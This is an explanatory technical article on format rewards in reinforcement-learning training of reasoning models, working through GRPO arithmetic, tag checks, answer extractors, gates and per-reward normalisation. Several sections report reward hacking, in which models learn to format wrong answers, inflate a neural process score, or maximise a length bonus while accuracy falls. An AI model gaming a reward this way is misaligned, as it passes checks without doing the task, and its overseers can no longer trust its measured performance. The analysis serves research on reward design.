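# Format rewards and structured-output constraints in training reasoning models

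## What is a format reward?

A format reward is a score that a language model earns during training for the layout of its response, whether or not the response is correct. The working usually goes between text markers called "think" tags, and the final answer goes between "answer" tags or in a box made with the typesetting system LaTeX. Developers use format rewards mostly for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. These models normally also earn an accuracy reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

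Both rewards belong to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. For language models, the score used to come mostly from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which responses people prefer. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, RLVR replaces the reward model with a verification function. For a maths problem, the function compares the model's answer with the known one. For a programming task, where many solutions are acceptable, it can run a unit test.

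### From rollouts to advantages

One step of RLVR goes like this:

1. The training software takes a question and samples several complete responses to it from the current model. Each response is a rollout. Sampling is random, so the rollouts differ.
2. A program scores every rollout.
3. An optimiser adjusts the model's parameters so that the better rollouts become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

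The software then repeats this with new questions for thousands of steps. Each question needs only a checkable answer, not a worked solution written by a person.

"Better" needs a yardstick, and the most common one in this literature comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout with the others for the same question. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it for the models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and gives the formula as

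$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here *G* is the number of rollouts for the question, and *r_i* is the total reward of rollout *i*. Without a subscript, *r* stands for all *G* rewards, and the formula uses their mean and standard deviation (std). *A_i* is the rollout's advantage. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

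Suppose a model produces 16 rollouts for one question, and 4 are correct. Each correct rollout receives a reward of 1 and each wrong one receives 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The full GRPO objective multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the rollout's probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that produced it. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from changing that ratio, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy.

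This formula depends only on differences within the group. If all 16 rollouts earn the same bonus for their layout, the mean rises by that bonus and the subtraction removes it. The model can therefore learn a layout from a format reward only while some rollouts have it and others lack it. When all the total rewards are equal, the standard deviation is zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), a technical handbook, adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and every advantage is then zero.

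The formula also takes in a single total per rollout. The software adds the point for layout to the point for the answer, so the advantage doesn't distinguish between them, and the optimiser reinforces the whole response either way.

### The reward of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, made this recipe famous. DeepSeek trained it by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which has been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. Its average accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training.

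A base model only continues text, so DeepSeek wrapped each question in a fixed template. The template describes a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant thinks it through before answering. The reasoning goes inside think tags and the answer inside answer tags, and the template shows this pattern once. DeepSeek left out advice on how to reason, such as instructions to reflect or use a particular strategy, because the researchers wanted to see what the model would develop by itself.

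The reward consisted of rules, in two parts:

- The accuracy reward depends on whether the response is correct. For maths the model has to put its final answer in a specified format, for example in a box, so that a rule can check it. For programming problems from the site LeetCode, a compiler runs the code against prepared test cases.
- The format reward enforces the placing of the thinking process between the think tags.

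DeepSeek avoided neural reward models here because a model may learn to exploit them during large-scale training. This is called reward hacking, where a model raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

Accounts differ on how much the format counted relative to the answer. The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* lists the two rewards without weights. In the revised version, DeepSeek combines them "with the same weight" and samples 16 outputs per question. Roitman gives a format weight of 0.1 "in the original implementation" and 8 outputs per question. DeepSeek's own account contradicts both of Roitman's figures and should take precedence.

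*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) also uses a weight of 0.1. It gives 1.0 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for a well-formatted response, and describes this reward as similar to DeepSeek's general approach. Perhaps the handbook's number comes from a recipe of this kind, but that is a guess.

This variety was to be expected, because each group that set out to rebuild DeepSeek's method had to write its own reward code. DeepSeek published its models without the training data or the full implementation, and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the many efforts to rebuild the method.

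### Why developers want a fixed layout

The simplest reason to specify a format is that a scoring program has to find the answer before it can check it. In a long chain of reasoning, the answer may appear next to several numbers that the model tried and rejected. Putting the answer in a box or between a pair of tags lets the program locate it.

Tags also separate the reasoning from the final answer. OpenAI's o1, for instance, shows users only the final answer. A developer who wants to do the same with an open model needs a reliable marker of where the reasoning ends.

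Output must follow its format more strictly when another program has to read it. In *Learning to Explore* (2026), the model acts step by step in an environment and writes each action in a box. The researchers added an all-or-nothing format reward to encourage structured output that a program can parse. The model in *VideoBrain* (2026) calls tools to choose which frames of a long video to look at. The format check also covers these tool calls, which must be valid JSON (a standard notation for data) and must not repeat one another.

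Some researchers want format rewards to do more than keep responses tidy. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), the format reward, a rule about text markers, is meant to elicit step-by-step reasoning without prior training on example responses, and to discourage empty thoughts and endless loops.

### What the checks look for

The simplest check tests the whole layout with one regular expression, a pattern that a program can match against text. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used open training library, describes a function that returns 1.0 if the reasoning is between think tags and 0.0 otherwise.

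All-or-nothing checks give no credit for getting close. Open-R1, Hugging Face's open reconstruction of DeepSeek's method, has a gentler function that awards a quarter of a point for each tag that occurs exactly once. In simplified form:

```
score = 0
for tag in [open_think, close_think, open_answer, close_answer]:
    if response.count(tag) == 1:
        score = score + 0.25
```

A response with one opening and one closing think tag but no answer tags scores 0.5. A response with a second opening think tag loses 0.25. The reward function doesn't check the order of the tags or the text between them.

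*SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapted the Open-R1 code to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on logic puzzles. It used two format rewards, one based on the tag count and the other on a regular expression for the full sequence of thinking followed by answer. The second reward equaled the share of the response's characters inside the matched pattern, so a stray paragraph after the closing answer tag lowered it slightly. Each format reward had a weight of 0.05, against 1.0 for a correct answer, so together they added at most 0.1.

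The two functions can score the same text differently. The regular expression allows at most one whitespace character between the thinking and the answer. If a model leaves a blank line there, which takes two line breaks, the text doesn't match and that function gives no reward, while the tag-counting function still gives the full reward.

Open R1's *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models* describes a subtler mismatch that the Open-R1 team ran into. For some of DeepSeek's smaller models, the chat template already ends the prompt with the opening think tag, so the model never writes that tag. Because the check covers only what the model writes, the regular expression is unlikely to match. In one run, the accuracy reward rose while the format reward stayed at 0. The fix was to put the missing tag back before running the check.

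Other checks test whether there is any content. *Structure Over Scale* gives a reward of 0.375 for a closing think tag and another 0.375 for any non-empty text after it. In *VideoBrain*, every tag pair must enclose something, and a failed check cancels the entire reward rather than just a bonus. The equivalent check for maths requires a non-empty answer box, and it passes even if the number in the box is wrong.

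A format reward can also include a reward for length. In *TinyLLaVA-Video-R1* (2025), a small video model earns half a point if each of the four tags appears only once, and then up to another half point that grows with the length of its thinking.

### Strict and lenient extraction

Even without a separate format reward, a response's layout can affect its reward through the answer extractor, the code that finds the final answer. A strict extractor looks only in the required place, while a lenient one searches the whole text.

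*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), which also trains from a base model, is a clear example of the strict kind. It uses no separate format reward. Its reward function compares the text between the answer tags with the reference answer and gives 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. A correct answer outside the tags scores 0, so training still favours the tags. One can call this an implicit format reward, as opposed to an explicit one, which has its own term in the sum.

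Many recipes contain both an explicit format reward and an accuracy reward that depends on the format. DeepSeek rewarded the use of think tags, and its accuracy reward for maths required the answer to be in the specified place. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.environments.rewards* module has one function for the format and another that compares the expression inside the answer tag with the correct one.

*Structure Over Scale* uses a lenient extractor that strips out all the formatting tags and takes the last box anywhere in the response. It then uses a maths library that recognises 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer. The extractor still ignores any answer that isn't in a box. Even looser extractors take the last number in the text, which is sometimes the wrong one. For example, they would take 400 from "the result is 408, a little over 400".

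A small example makes the difference concrete. Four rollouts answer the question "What is 17 times 24?", for which the correct answer is 408.

- Reply A is right and tagged. It adds 340 and 68 between think tags and gives 408 between answer tags.
- Reply B is right and untagged. It has the same working in plain prose and ends with 408.
- Reply C is wrong and tagged. It has every tag in place, but it adds 340 and 58 and gives 398.
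- Reply D is wrong and untagged. It makes the same slip in plain prose.

The table assumes an accuracy reward of 1 and a format reward of 0.1. The strict extractor reads only the text between the answer tags, and the lenient one takes the last number in the response.

| Reply | Format reward | Accuracy reward, strict | Accuracy reward, lenient | Total, strict | Total, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
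| A: right, tagged | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| B: right, untagged | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| C: wrong, tagged | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D: wrong, untagged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* uses the same four values as the lenient totals. Without the explicit format reward, A and B tie at 1 under the lenient extractor, so the reward no longer favours tags. Under the strict extractor, A would still be the only reply to earn anything.

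Reply B gets the sum right, but with the strict extractor it scores no better than D, which got the sum wrong, and worse than C, which also got it wrong but has correct tags. If the four replies form one GRPO group, the lenient totals give B an advantage of about +0.90, which makes it more likely after training, while the strict totals give it about −0.65, which makes it less likely.

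## How does the rule for combining format and correctness change what is learned?

Training with a strict extractor suppresses reply B, which gives the right answer without tags. The rule that combines the two rewards can also suppress it, even when the extractor finds every answer. The following comparison keeps the lenient extractor and the four replies to "What is 17 times 24?" and changes only the rule. It uses the population standard deviation, which averages the squared deviations over all four replies.

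| Rule | Rewards (A, B, C, D) | A: right, tagged | B: right, untagged | C: wrong, tagged | D: wrong, untagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2, 1, 1, 0 | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Format weight of 0.1 | 1.1, 1, 0.1, 0 | +1.09 | +0.90 | −0.90 | −1.09 |
| −1 for missing format | 1, −1, 0, −1 | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| Gate: pays only if right and tagged | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

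With equal weights, which DeepSeek's revised paper describes, B (the right sum without tags) and C (a wrong sum with tags) earn the same reward, and training pushes neither reply up or down. With a format weight of 0.1, B earns more than C, as one would want. In general, if the format weight is *w*, B's reward is (1 − *w*)/2 above the group's mean and C's is the same distance below it, before the division by the standard deviation. Training therefore favours B when *w* is below 1 and C when it is above 1.

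The penalty rule reinforces the wrong tagged answer and suppresses the right untagged one as strongly as it suppresses D, the wrong untagged one. This happens because the penalty replaces the grade, so a response without tags gets −1 whether or not its answer is right. If the software instead graded every response and then subtracted 1 for missing tags, the rewards would be 1, 0, 0 and −1. These are the equal-weight rewards shifted down by 1, so the advantages would be identical to those in the first row.

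Larger penalties make this worse. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025), which trains models for social interaction, gives −2 to a response that breaks the format. Other responses get an answer score between 0 and 1, multiplied by a length factor. If A scored 1 and C scored 0 under this rule, C's advantage would rise to +0.58. As the penalty grows, the advantages approach +1 for every tagged reply and −1 for every untagged one, and correctness stops mattering. In this group, C's advantage is positive whenever the penalty is larger than 0.5.

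Under the gate, only A receives a reward. *Open-Reasoner-Zero*'s strict extractor produces the same totals. C no longer gets a reward for its tags, but B also gets none for its correct arithmetic.

All four rules are equivalent once every rollout has its tags, because a format reward that every rollout earns cancels out. The choice of rule therefore matters while compliance is mixed, as it typically is at the start of training from a base model. Compliance can stay mixed much longer on questions where some responses hit the length limit before the closing tag.

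### When every reply is wrong

The rules differ more on hard questions. If four replies are all wrong and only two have tags, an additive rule gives them *w*, *w*, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both *w*/2, so the tagged replies have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The weight cancels out, so a format reward of 0.1 has the same effect in this group as a format reward of 1.

The same holds for any mixture. If a share *s* of the wrong replies has tags, each tagged reply has the advantage

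$$A_{\text{tagged}} = \frac{w - sw}{w\sqrt{s(1-s)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-s}{s}}$$

One tagged reply among 16 wrong ones gets +3.87. That is also what a single correct answer would get among 16 tagged replies, so the optimiser treats a tidy failure on one question like a rare success on another. (The tiny constant that some software adds to the denominator makes a difference only if the format weight is comparably tiny.)

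A small weight thus settles the order of B and C, but training still pushes the model to put wrong answers in the correct format. Some of this pressure is useful because a base model needs a signal to learn the tags, but it also reinforces any bad reasoning or guesswork between them.

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by analyzing the gradient of a reward with three descending levels. According to this analysis, when problems are hard to solve but easy to format, a model will tend to hack the reward by learning thinking that leads to well-formatted output. The paper derives a "debiased" reward that corrects for this, using the shares of correct answers and correct formats among the rollouts in each batch.

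A simpler change is to skip dividing by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, does this because the division gives extra weight to very easy or very hard questions, where rewards barely vary. The four wrong replies then get the following results.

| Rule | Advantages with division | Advantages without division |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | +1 and −1 | +0.5 and −0.5 |
| Format weight of 0.1 | +1 and −1 | +0.05 and −0.05 |
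| −1 for missing format | +1 and −1 | +0.5 and −0.5 |
| Gate | 0 | 0 |

The weight now has its presumably intended effect. When all the replies in a group are tagged and half are correct, the undivided advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, so with a weight of 0.1 the format signal is a tenth as strong as the accuracy signal.

The French company Mistral used a version of this for its first reasoning model, described in *Magistral* (2025). A response that breaks the format gets 0 and is not graded further. One that passes gets 0.1, and a correct answer adds 0.9. To follow the format, a response must start with a think tag, contain exactly one pair of think tags, and then give a boxed answer for maths or a marked code block for programming. If A and C also had the box, the four replies would earn 1, 0, 0.1 and 0, so C would still do slightly better than B.

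Mistral subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of a whole minibatch, the set of rollouts used for one update. Before that division, A is 0.725 above its group's mean, while a tagged reply in the all-wrong group is only 0.05 above. Dividing both by the same number keeps the ratio at about 15 to 1. But if every reply in the minibatch were wrong and half of each group were tagged, the division would bring the advantages back to +1 and −1. A small format weight therefore keeps the format signal relatively small only when there are correct answers elsewhere in the minibatch. Mistral made such answers more likely by filtering out problems that a reference model never solved in 16 attempts.

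Removing the division also reduced format compliance in an experiment on tool use. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 100 steps to write its reasoning, tool calls and final response in three kinds of tags, using 4,000 examples and four rollouts per question. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 depending on how well the tool calls matched the reference. On the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a test of tool calling, format compliance averaged over five runs was 4.7% before training, 76.3% after ordinary GRPO and 0% after GRPO without the division. Accuracy hardly differed, at 30.2% with the division and 29.3% without it.

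One possible reason is that two rollouts could differ by up to 6 points in correctness but by only 1 point in format, and without the division nothing corrects for this imbalance. The model also started with few well-formatted responses to learn from. The experiment didn't vary the size of the format reward, so this explanation is an inference. Read with the table above, it suggests that removing the division has a drawback, because a small format reward then has little effect on training. This is a problem if the model hasn't learned the format yet.

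*Magistral* compares division by group, division by minibatch and no division, and finds no significant difference in benchmark performance or in how response length grew. This doesn't contradict the tool-calling result, since neither benchmark performance nor response length measures format compliance.

### When a format bonus favours short answers

An additive format reward can also encourage shorter reasoning. Long responses sometimes hit the token limit before the closing tags and miss the reward, which rarely happens with short ones.

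Suppose a short response is correct with probability *p₀* and always finishes in format. Long reasoning raises the probability of a correct answer to *p₁*, but only a share *q* of long responses finishes in format. With a lenient extractor and format weight *w*, the expected rewards are

$$R_{\text{short}} = p_0 + w, \qquad R_{\text{long}} = p_1 + wq$$

Short responses earn more when

$$w(1-q) > p_1 - p_0$$

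The left side is the format reward that a long response loses on average, and the right side is the accuracy it gains.

If *p₀* = 0.20, *p₁* = 0.40 and *q* = 0.7, long reasoning doubles the accuracy, but 30% of long responses don't finish. With a format weight of 1, the short response has an expected reward of 1.20 and the long one 1.10, so training favours the short response even though it's right half as often. With a weight of 0.1, the expected rewards are 0.30 and 0.47, so training favours the long response. The break-even weight is about 0.67.

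That threshold depends heavily on the question, so a developer can't tell from the weight alone whether a recipe is safe. On a very hard question, long reasoning might raise the chance of success only from 0 to 0.02. The break-even weight then falls to about 0.067, so even a format weight of 0.1 favours giving up early, with the short response earning 0.10 on average and the long one 0.09.

The break-even weight also depends on which responses *p₁* covers. In the first example, *p₁* is the accuracy over all long responses, including any that state the answer before being cut off. If 0.40 were instead the accuracy of only the finished long responses, and the rest never reached an answer, the accuracy over all long responses would be 0.28 and the break-even weight would be about 0.27.

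There are two ways to address this problem. One is to raise the token limit, which increases *q*. Mistral twice raised the length a response could reach without a penalty, from 16,000 to 24,000 tokens and then to 32,000, to keep response length from stagnating. The other is a gate, which rewards only responses that are both correct and in the right format, so the weight no longer affects the comparison. A short response then earns more on average only if it is more likely than a long one to be both finished and correct.

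The inequality concerns average rewards, so it predicts which way a model will move but not how fast. Among these designs, the closest measurement comes from Liu and colleagues, who rewarded brevity directly. They trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on competition maths, giving one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward came close to its maximum within about 100 steps, while the correctness reward fell. With ordinary GRPO, correctness later recovered but began to decline again after about 400 steps. A format reward encourages brevity less directly, and this experiment doesn't show how much weaker its effect would be.

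### Caps and smaller weights

Many developers try to prevent these problems by making the format reward smaller than the accuracy reward. In *Structure Over Scale*, for example, the two format bonuses add up to at most 0.75, while a correct answer earns 1.0. The paper argues that this limit prevents reward hacking because optimisation will favour correctness.

The cap covers only the bonuses. *Structure Over Scale* also has penalties:

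- 0.75 for inventing a further turn by the user
- 0.6 for an empty thinking block
- 0.5 for heavy repetition
- 0.3 for missing or unclosed tags.

If all four replies box their answers so that the paper's extractor can find them, these rules give A 1.75 and C 0.75. B gets 1.0 for its answer and no format bonus, and on a plain reading of the rules it loses 0.3 for its missing tags, which leaves 0.70. D gets −0.30. So C, which is wrong but tagged, narrowly beats B, which is right but untagged, despite the cap. Having the tags makes a difference of 1.05 points once the penalty is included, slightly more than the 1.0 for a correct answer.

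The paper does not divide rewards by their standard deviation, so these sizes carry over into training. In a group of wrong replies where half have tags, the advantages are about +0.53 for replies with tags and −0.53 for those without. A cap that keeps the format bonus below the accuracy reward does not prevent this difference, because no reply in the group earns an accuracy reward.

Qwen3-8B's base model still reached 84% on a set of hard maths problems in its best runs with this recipe. The paper argues for the cap, but its comparisons don't test it, because they vary how the model's weights are updated and keep the reward fixed.

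Liu and colleagues directly tested the effect of lowering a reward's weight, though for length rather than format. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with the length reward at weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and measured what share of responses exceeded the length limit. Reducing the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed this share on AIME problems (by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points with GRPO). The model exceeded the limit clearly more often only at 0.25. The researchers conclude that when one reward is much easier to earn than the other, the model tends to maximise the easier one unless the difference in weights is large enough to make up for the difference in difficulty.

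The format reward, like the length reward, is usually easier to get than the correctness reward, so the lesson from length probably applies to format. It is also consistent with the arithmetic for groups in which every reply is wrong, where any positive format weight gives the same advantages. However, a sweep over several format weights would be better evidence than an analogy with length.

### Gates

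The term "gate" covers designs that treat B, the correct but untagged reply, differently. Mistral's rule gives the accuracy reward only if the format is right, so B gets nothing. The reverse rule gives the format bonus only if the answer is correct. With equal weights, the four replies then earn 2, 1, 0 and 0, and their advantages are +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. These are the same advantages as under the −1 penalty, but with B and C swapped, so training now mildly reinforces B instead of C.

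This second kind of gate needs a lenient extractor that can recognise a right answer outside the tags. The gate can still teach the format on easy questions. If all four replies are right and two have tags, the tagged ones get +1 and the others −1 after division, again whatever the weight. On questions that the model never solves, every reward is zero and so is every advantage. The model therefore can't earn reward by formatting a wrong answer, but it also can't learn the format from those questions. A base model that rarely solves anything may take a long time to learn the tags.

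Verma's (2026) main recommendation on reward design is a gate of this kind, in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about failed small-budget training runs and how they were fixed. Verma trained a model with 4 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool. The first reward added points for correctness to points for behaviour, such as grounding answers in the search results and following the format. The total reward rose while accuracy on held-out questions fell. Verma argues that changing the weights on these points would only move the problem, because the model could always earn some combination of behaviour points without a correct answer.

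The replacement uses F1, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap between the model's answer and the reference:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1) \times \text{behaviour}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The factor multiplying the behaviour score is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 when F1 is 1. A completely wrong answer therefore earns nothing for good behaviour. It also incurs no penalty for wasted searches, repeated searches or invalid actions, because those penalties are part of the behaviour score, so it scores the same with ten pointless searches as with one.

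Verma prefers a smooth gate to an all-or-nothing one, arguing that it keeps the reward differentiable and the updates stable. The differentiability argument is weak, because GRPO never differentiates the reward function, which can be any program. The smooth gate does give partial credit, so a nearly right answer with good behaviour can score higher than one without it.

In the book's comparison run without the gate, training didn't collapse, but performance was worse and declined. A constant gate did worst among the changes to the reward's structure, and a run rewarded on F1 alone collapsed and was over by about step 600. These results support gating this bundle of behaviours but don't isolate the effect of format. Verma also acknowledges that the book's sets of results for the search agent don't all agree.

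*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner comparison, on code generation. Besides rewards for format and for passing all the tests, it uses a neural reward model that scores the reasoning process from 0 to 1. This score is added only if the program passes every test. The researchers compared this rule with adding the score unconditionally and with multiplying it by the share of tests passed. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with each version and tracked its performance on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, over the first 500 steps.

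The strict gate did best throughout, and direct addition did worst. With direct addition, the process reward rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while the model's programs stopped improving. The soft gate also did worse than the strict one, which fits poorly with Verma's preference for smoothness. But the two settings differ, because a program that passes most of its tests is still wrong, whereas partial word overlap may mean that a short answer is nearly right. Verma argues for the smooth version over a strict one, while Fan and colleagues tested both.

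*ReCode* kept its additive format reward outside the gate. In a group of four wrong programs, two of which have the right tags, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the tagged programs still get an advantage of +1. The paper's evidence for gating therefore applies to a neural score that a model can inflate, not to the format reward.

The gate also provides a signal when every program in a group is correct. Accuracy alone gives none there, but the process reward still distinguishes good reasoning from bad. The researchers count this as a benefit, and it may be one, but dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies tiny differences. If two correct programs have process scores of 0.50 and two have 0.52, standard GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1, even if the reward model isn't precise enough for that difference to be meaningful.

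The length experiments provide a third comparison, in which Liu and colleagues retrained DeepSeek-R1-7B with the length reward given only for correct answers. With ordinary GRPO, this condition relaxed the easy length objective, as intended, raising the share of AIME responses over the limit from 2.1% to 29.2%. The effect on accuracy was inconsistent. Accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% on AIME but fell by about one percentage point on three of the other four maths benchmarks. The condition also made the effect of the length weight more predictable, as lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the number of long responses.

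Other recipes are designed around the same principle. *Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) steers a model towards words such as "however" and "since" at uncertain points, to make its reasoning more varied. It gives the bonus only to correct maths responses in which the model produced one of the promoted words.

The remaining difficulty with gates is how to start training. Verma warns that if almost every answer is wrong, the gate stays shut and the model learns nothing from the behaviour rewards. The book's remedies are to train on example responses first, give partial credit, or begin with easier questions. Mistral tested partial credit by rewarding programs for the fraction of tests they passed. Compared with an all-or-nothing reward, this discarded three times less data over 250 steps of training a 24-billion-parameter model, but the model finished 2% lower on LiveCodeBench.

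### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO adds up the rewards and then normalises the total. Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed, does it the other way round. It calculates an advantage for each reward within the group and adds these up:

$$A_i = w_{\text{acc}}\,\frac{r_i^{\text{acc}} - \text{mean}(r^{\text{acc}})}{\text{std}(r^{\text{acc}})} + w_{\text{fmt}}\,\frac{r_i^{\text{fmt}} - \text{mean}(r^{\text{fmt}})}{\text{std}(r^{\text{fmt}})}$$

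A final step subtracts the batch mean from these sums and divides by the batch standard deviation, so that the advantages don't grow as developers add more rewards. Training occasionally failed to converge without this step.

GDPO was motivated by the fact that GRPO sometimes gives a larger success the same advantage as a smaller one. With two rollouts and two rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the rollouts' total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. Before the batch step, GDPO gives −0.71 and +0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and +1.41 in the second. (The paper uses the sample standard deviation, which gives smaller values than the population version.)

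Normalizing each reward separately changes little for the four replies. Half are right and half have tags, so each reward contributes +1 or −1. With equal weights the sums are 2, 0, 0 and −2, and B and C still tie. The paper overstates its case on a similar example. Of three rollouts, two satisfy only the first reward and the third satisfies only the second, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives no signal. The researchers expect GDPO to produce non-zero advantages. It does for each reward, but the two sets of advantages are exact opposites and cancel when weighted equally.

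The main difference appears when all the replies in a group are wrong. The accuracy part is then zero, and the format part is +1 or −1 multiplied by the format weight. With a weight of 0.1, the advantages are +0.1 and −0.1, so the weight matters again even though normalisation is kept. The batch step keeps these advantages in the same proportion to those of other groups, but, as in Mistral's version, the weight cancels if every group in the batch is like this.

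When nearly every reply follows the format, GDPO can heavily penalize a correct answer for missing its tags. Consider a group of 16 rollouts in which half are right and only one, a right answer, lacks its tags. Because tag failures are so rare in this group, that rollout's format advantage is −3.87, which far outweighs its correctness advantage of +1. With equal weights its total is −2.87, compared with −0.88 under ordinary GRPO. Reducing the format weight to 0.1 raises the GDPO total to +0.61.

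In the tool-calling experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 80.7% format compliance with GDPO, compared with 76.3% with GRPO, and 32.8% accuracy, compared with 30.2%. For the 3-billion-parameter model, compliance was 82.2% with GDPO and 81.6% with GRPO, and accuracy was 40.9% and 39.2%. These figures are averages over five runs. The smaller model's gains are respectable, but the larger model's 0.6-percentage-point gain in compliance could easily be noise.

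Among the designs here, this is the most direct experimental comparison of rules for combining a format reward with other rewards, but it comes from the method's inventors and covers two small models on one kind of task. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) later used GDPO to train a search agent, citing the finer signal it gives each reward. Verma, who titles a chapter "GDPO: The Per-Channel Idea That Failed", seems to have had less success with it.

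### Phasing the format reward out

Another option is to reward the format early in training and remove the reward later. This seems like a compromise between an additive rule, which can teach the model to use the tags before it can solve any problems, and a gate, which gives no reward for correctly formatted wrong answers.

Under ordinary GRPO, gradually reducing the format reward's weight from 1 to 0.1 to 0.01 leaves the advantages in an all-wrong group at +1 and −1, and they drop to zero only when the weight does. The reduction has a gradual effect only in groups that also differ in accuracy. Without dividing by the group's standard deviation, or with GDPO, the format pressure in the all-wrong group shrinks in proportion to the weight, provided that other groups in the batch contain correct answers.

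If every rollout already has its tags, removing the format reward has no immediate effect, because a reward that every rollout earns cancels out. Removing it does have an effect when some rollouts still lack tags. For long responses that run out of tokens, setting the weight to zero removes the left side of the short-answer inequality, so extra accuracy alone determines whether long reasoning earns more reward. However, the model may later start omitting tags, with no explicit reward to correct it.

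A strict extractor reduces this risk because untagged answers would still earn nothing. Any recipe in which other rewards depend on readable structure also reduces it. *GlobalRAG* (2025), which trains models to answer questions that require several searches, calls its all-or-nothing format reward a "front-door constraint". The software must parse a response before it can reward the plan and the individual steps, so a response that couldn't be parsed would lose those rewards even without the explicit format reward.

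## Does a reasoning model need a format reward?

A strict extractor can keep the tags in place by itself, so a developer might omit the explicit format reward from the start. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* did this with Qwen2.5 base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers were surprised that even before training, the base model was highly likely to use the layout. Early in training, it learned to do so consistently.

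The larger model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024 without a separate format reward, compared with 47.0% for DeepSeek's R1-Zero-style model, which was trained from the same base. So a separate format reward isn't necessary for a competitive result. The comparison doesn't show that leaving it out helped, because the two recipes also used different optimisers and data.

The paper goes further and calls its simple reward "not only sufficient but optimal", warning that complicated rewards leave room for reward hacking. It gives little evidence for this. The warning comes from preliminary experiments that the paper doesn't describe, and its ablations vary the optimiser's settings, the penalty for drifting from a reference model and the data, but not the reward.

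The layout still affected the reward, because the strict extractor rewarded only responses that were both correct and tagged. Training therefore needed a fair number of these at the start. Each training step used 128 questions with 64 responses each, for a total of 8,192. If a base model solves 10% of the problems and independently uses the tags half the time, about 410 of those responses earn a reward. If it uses the tags 1% of the time, only about 8 do.

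The prompt helped avoid the second situation. It describes the layout, tells the model again to put its answer in answer tags, and ends with an opening think tag, so the model only has to continue from there. The researchers also removed problems that a model never solved in testing.

### When a format penalty does harm

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SimpleRL-Zoo* that a rigid format reward can harm training. They trained ten base models with GRPO, each on about 8,000 maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, they compared this reward with one that gave −1 to any response that broke a format rule, such as the requirement to put the final answer in a box.

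With the correctness-only reward, Llama's average over six maths benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0%, and Qwen's rose from 40.3% to 55.2%. With the penalty, Llama's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and its training collapsed. Qwen followed the format at first under the penalty, but it later lost accuracy and its reasoning became much shorter. The paper presents this comparison as training curves rather than final scores, apparently from one run per setting, so it is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

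Zeng and colleagues explain that many base models can't follow the format at first, so the penalty lowers the reward for correct answers that are laid out wrongly. This fits Llama's results and the reward values, since a wrong boxed answer gets a higher reward than a right unboxed one. Mistral-7B failed in a similar way without a format reward when the researchers trained it on problems that were too hard for it. Its responses grew longer, but its accuracy didn't improve. Perhaps both models had too few successes to learn from.

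The prompt may have made things worse for Llama. In their main runs, the researchers gave it a simple prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning but doesn't mention a box, because more complex prompts made weak models produce irrelevant text. The paper doesn't specify which prompt the penalised run used. If it was the simple one, the penalty enforced a rule that wasn't in the prompt.

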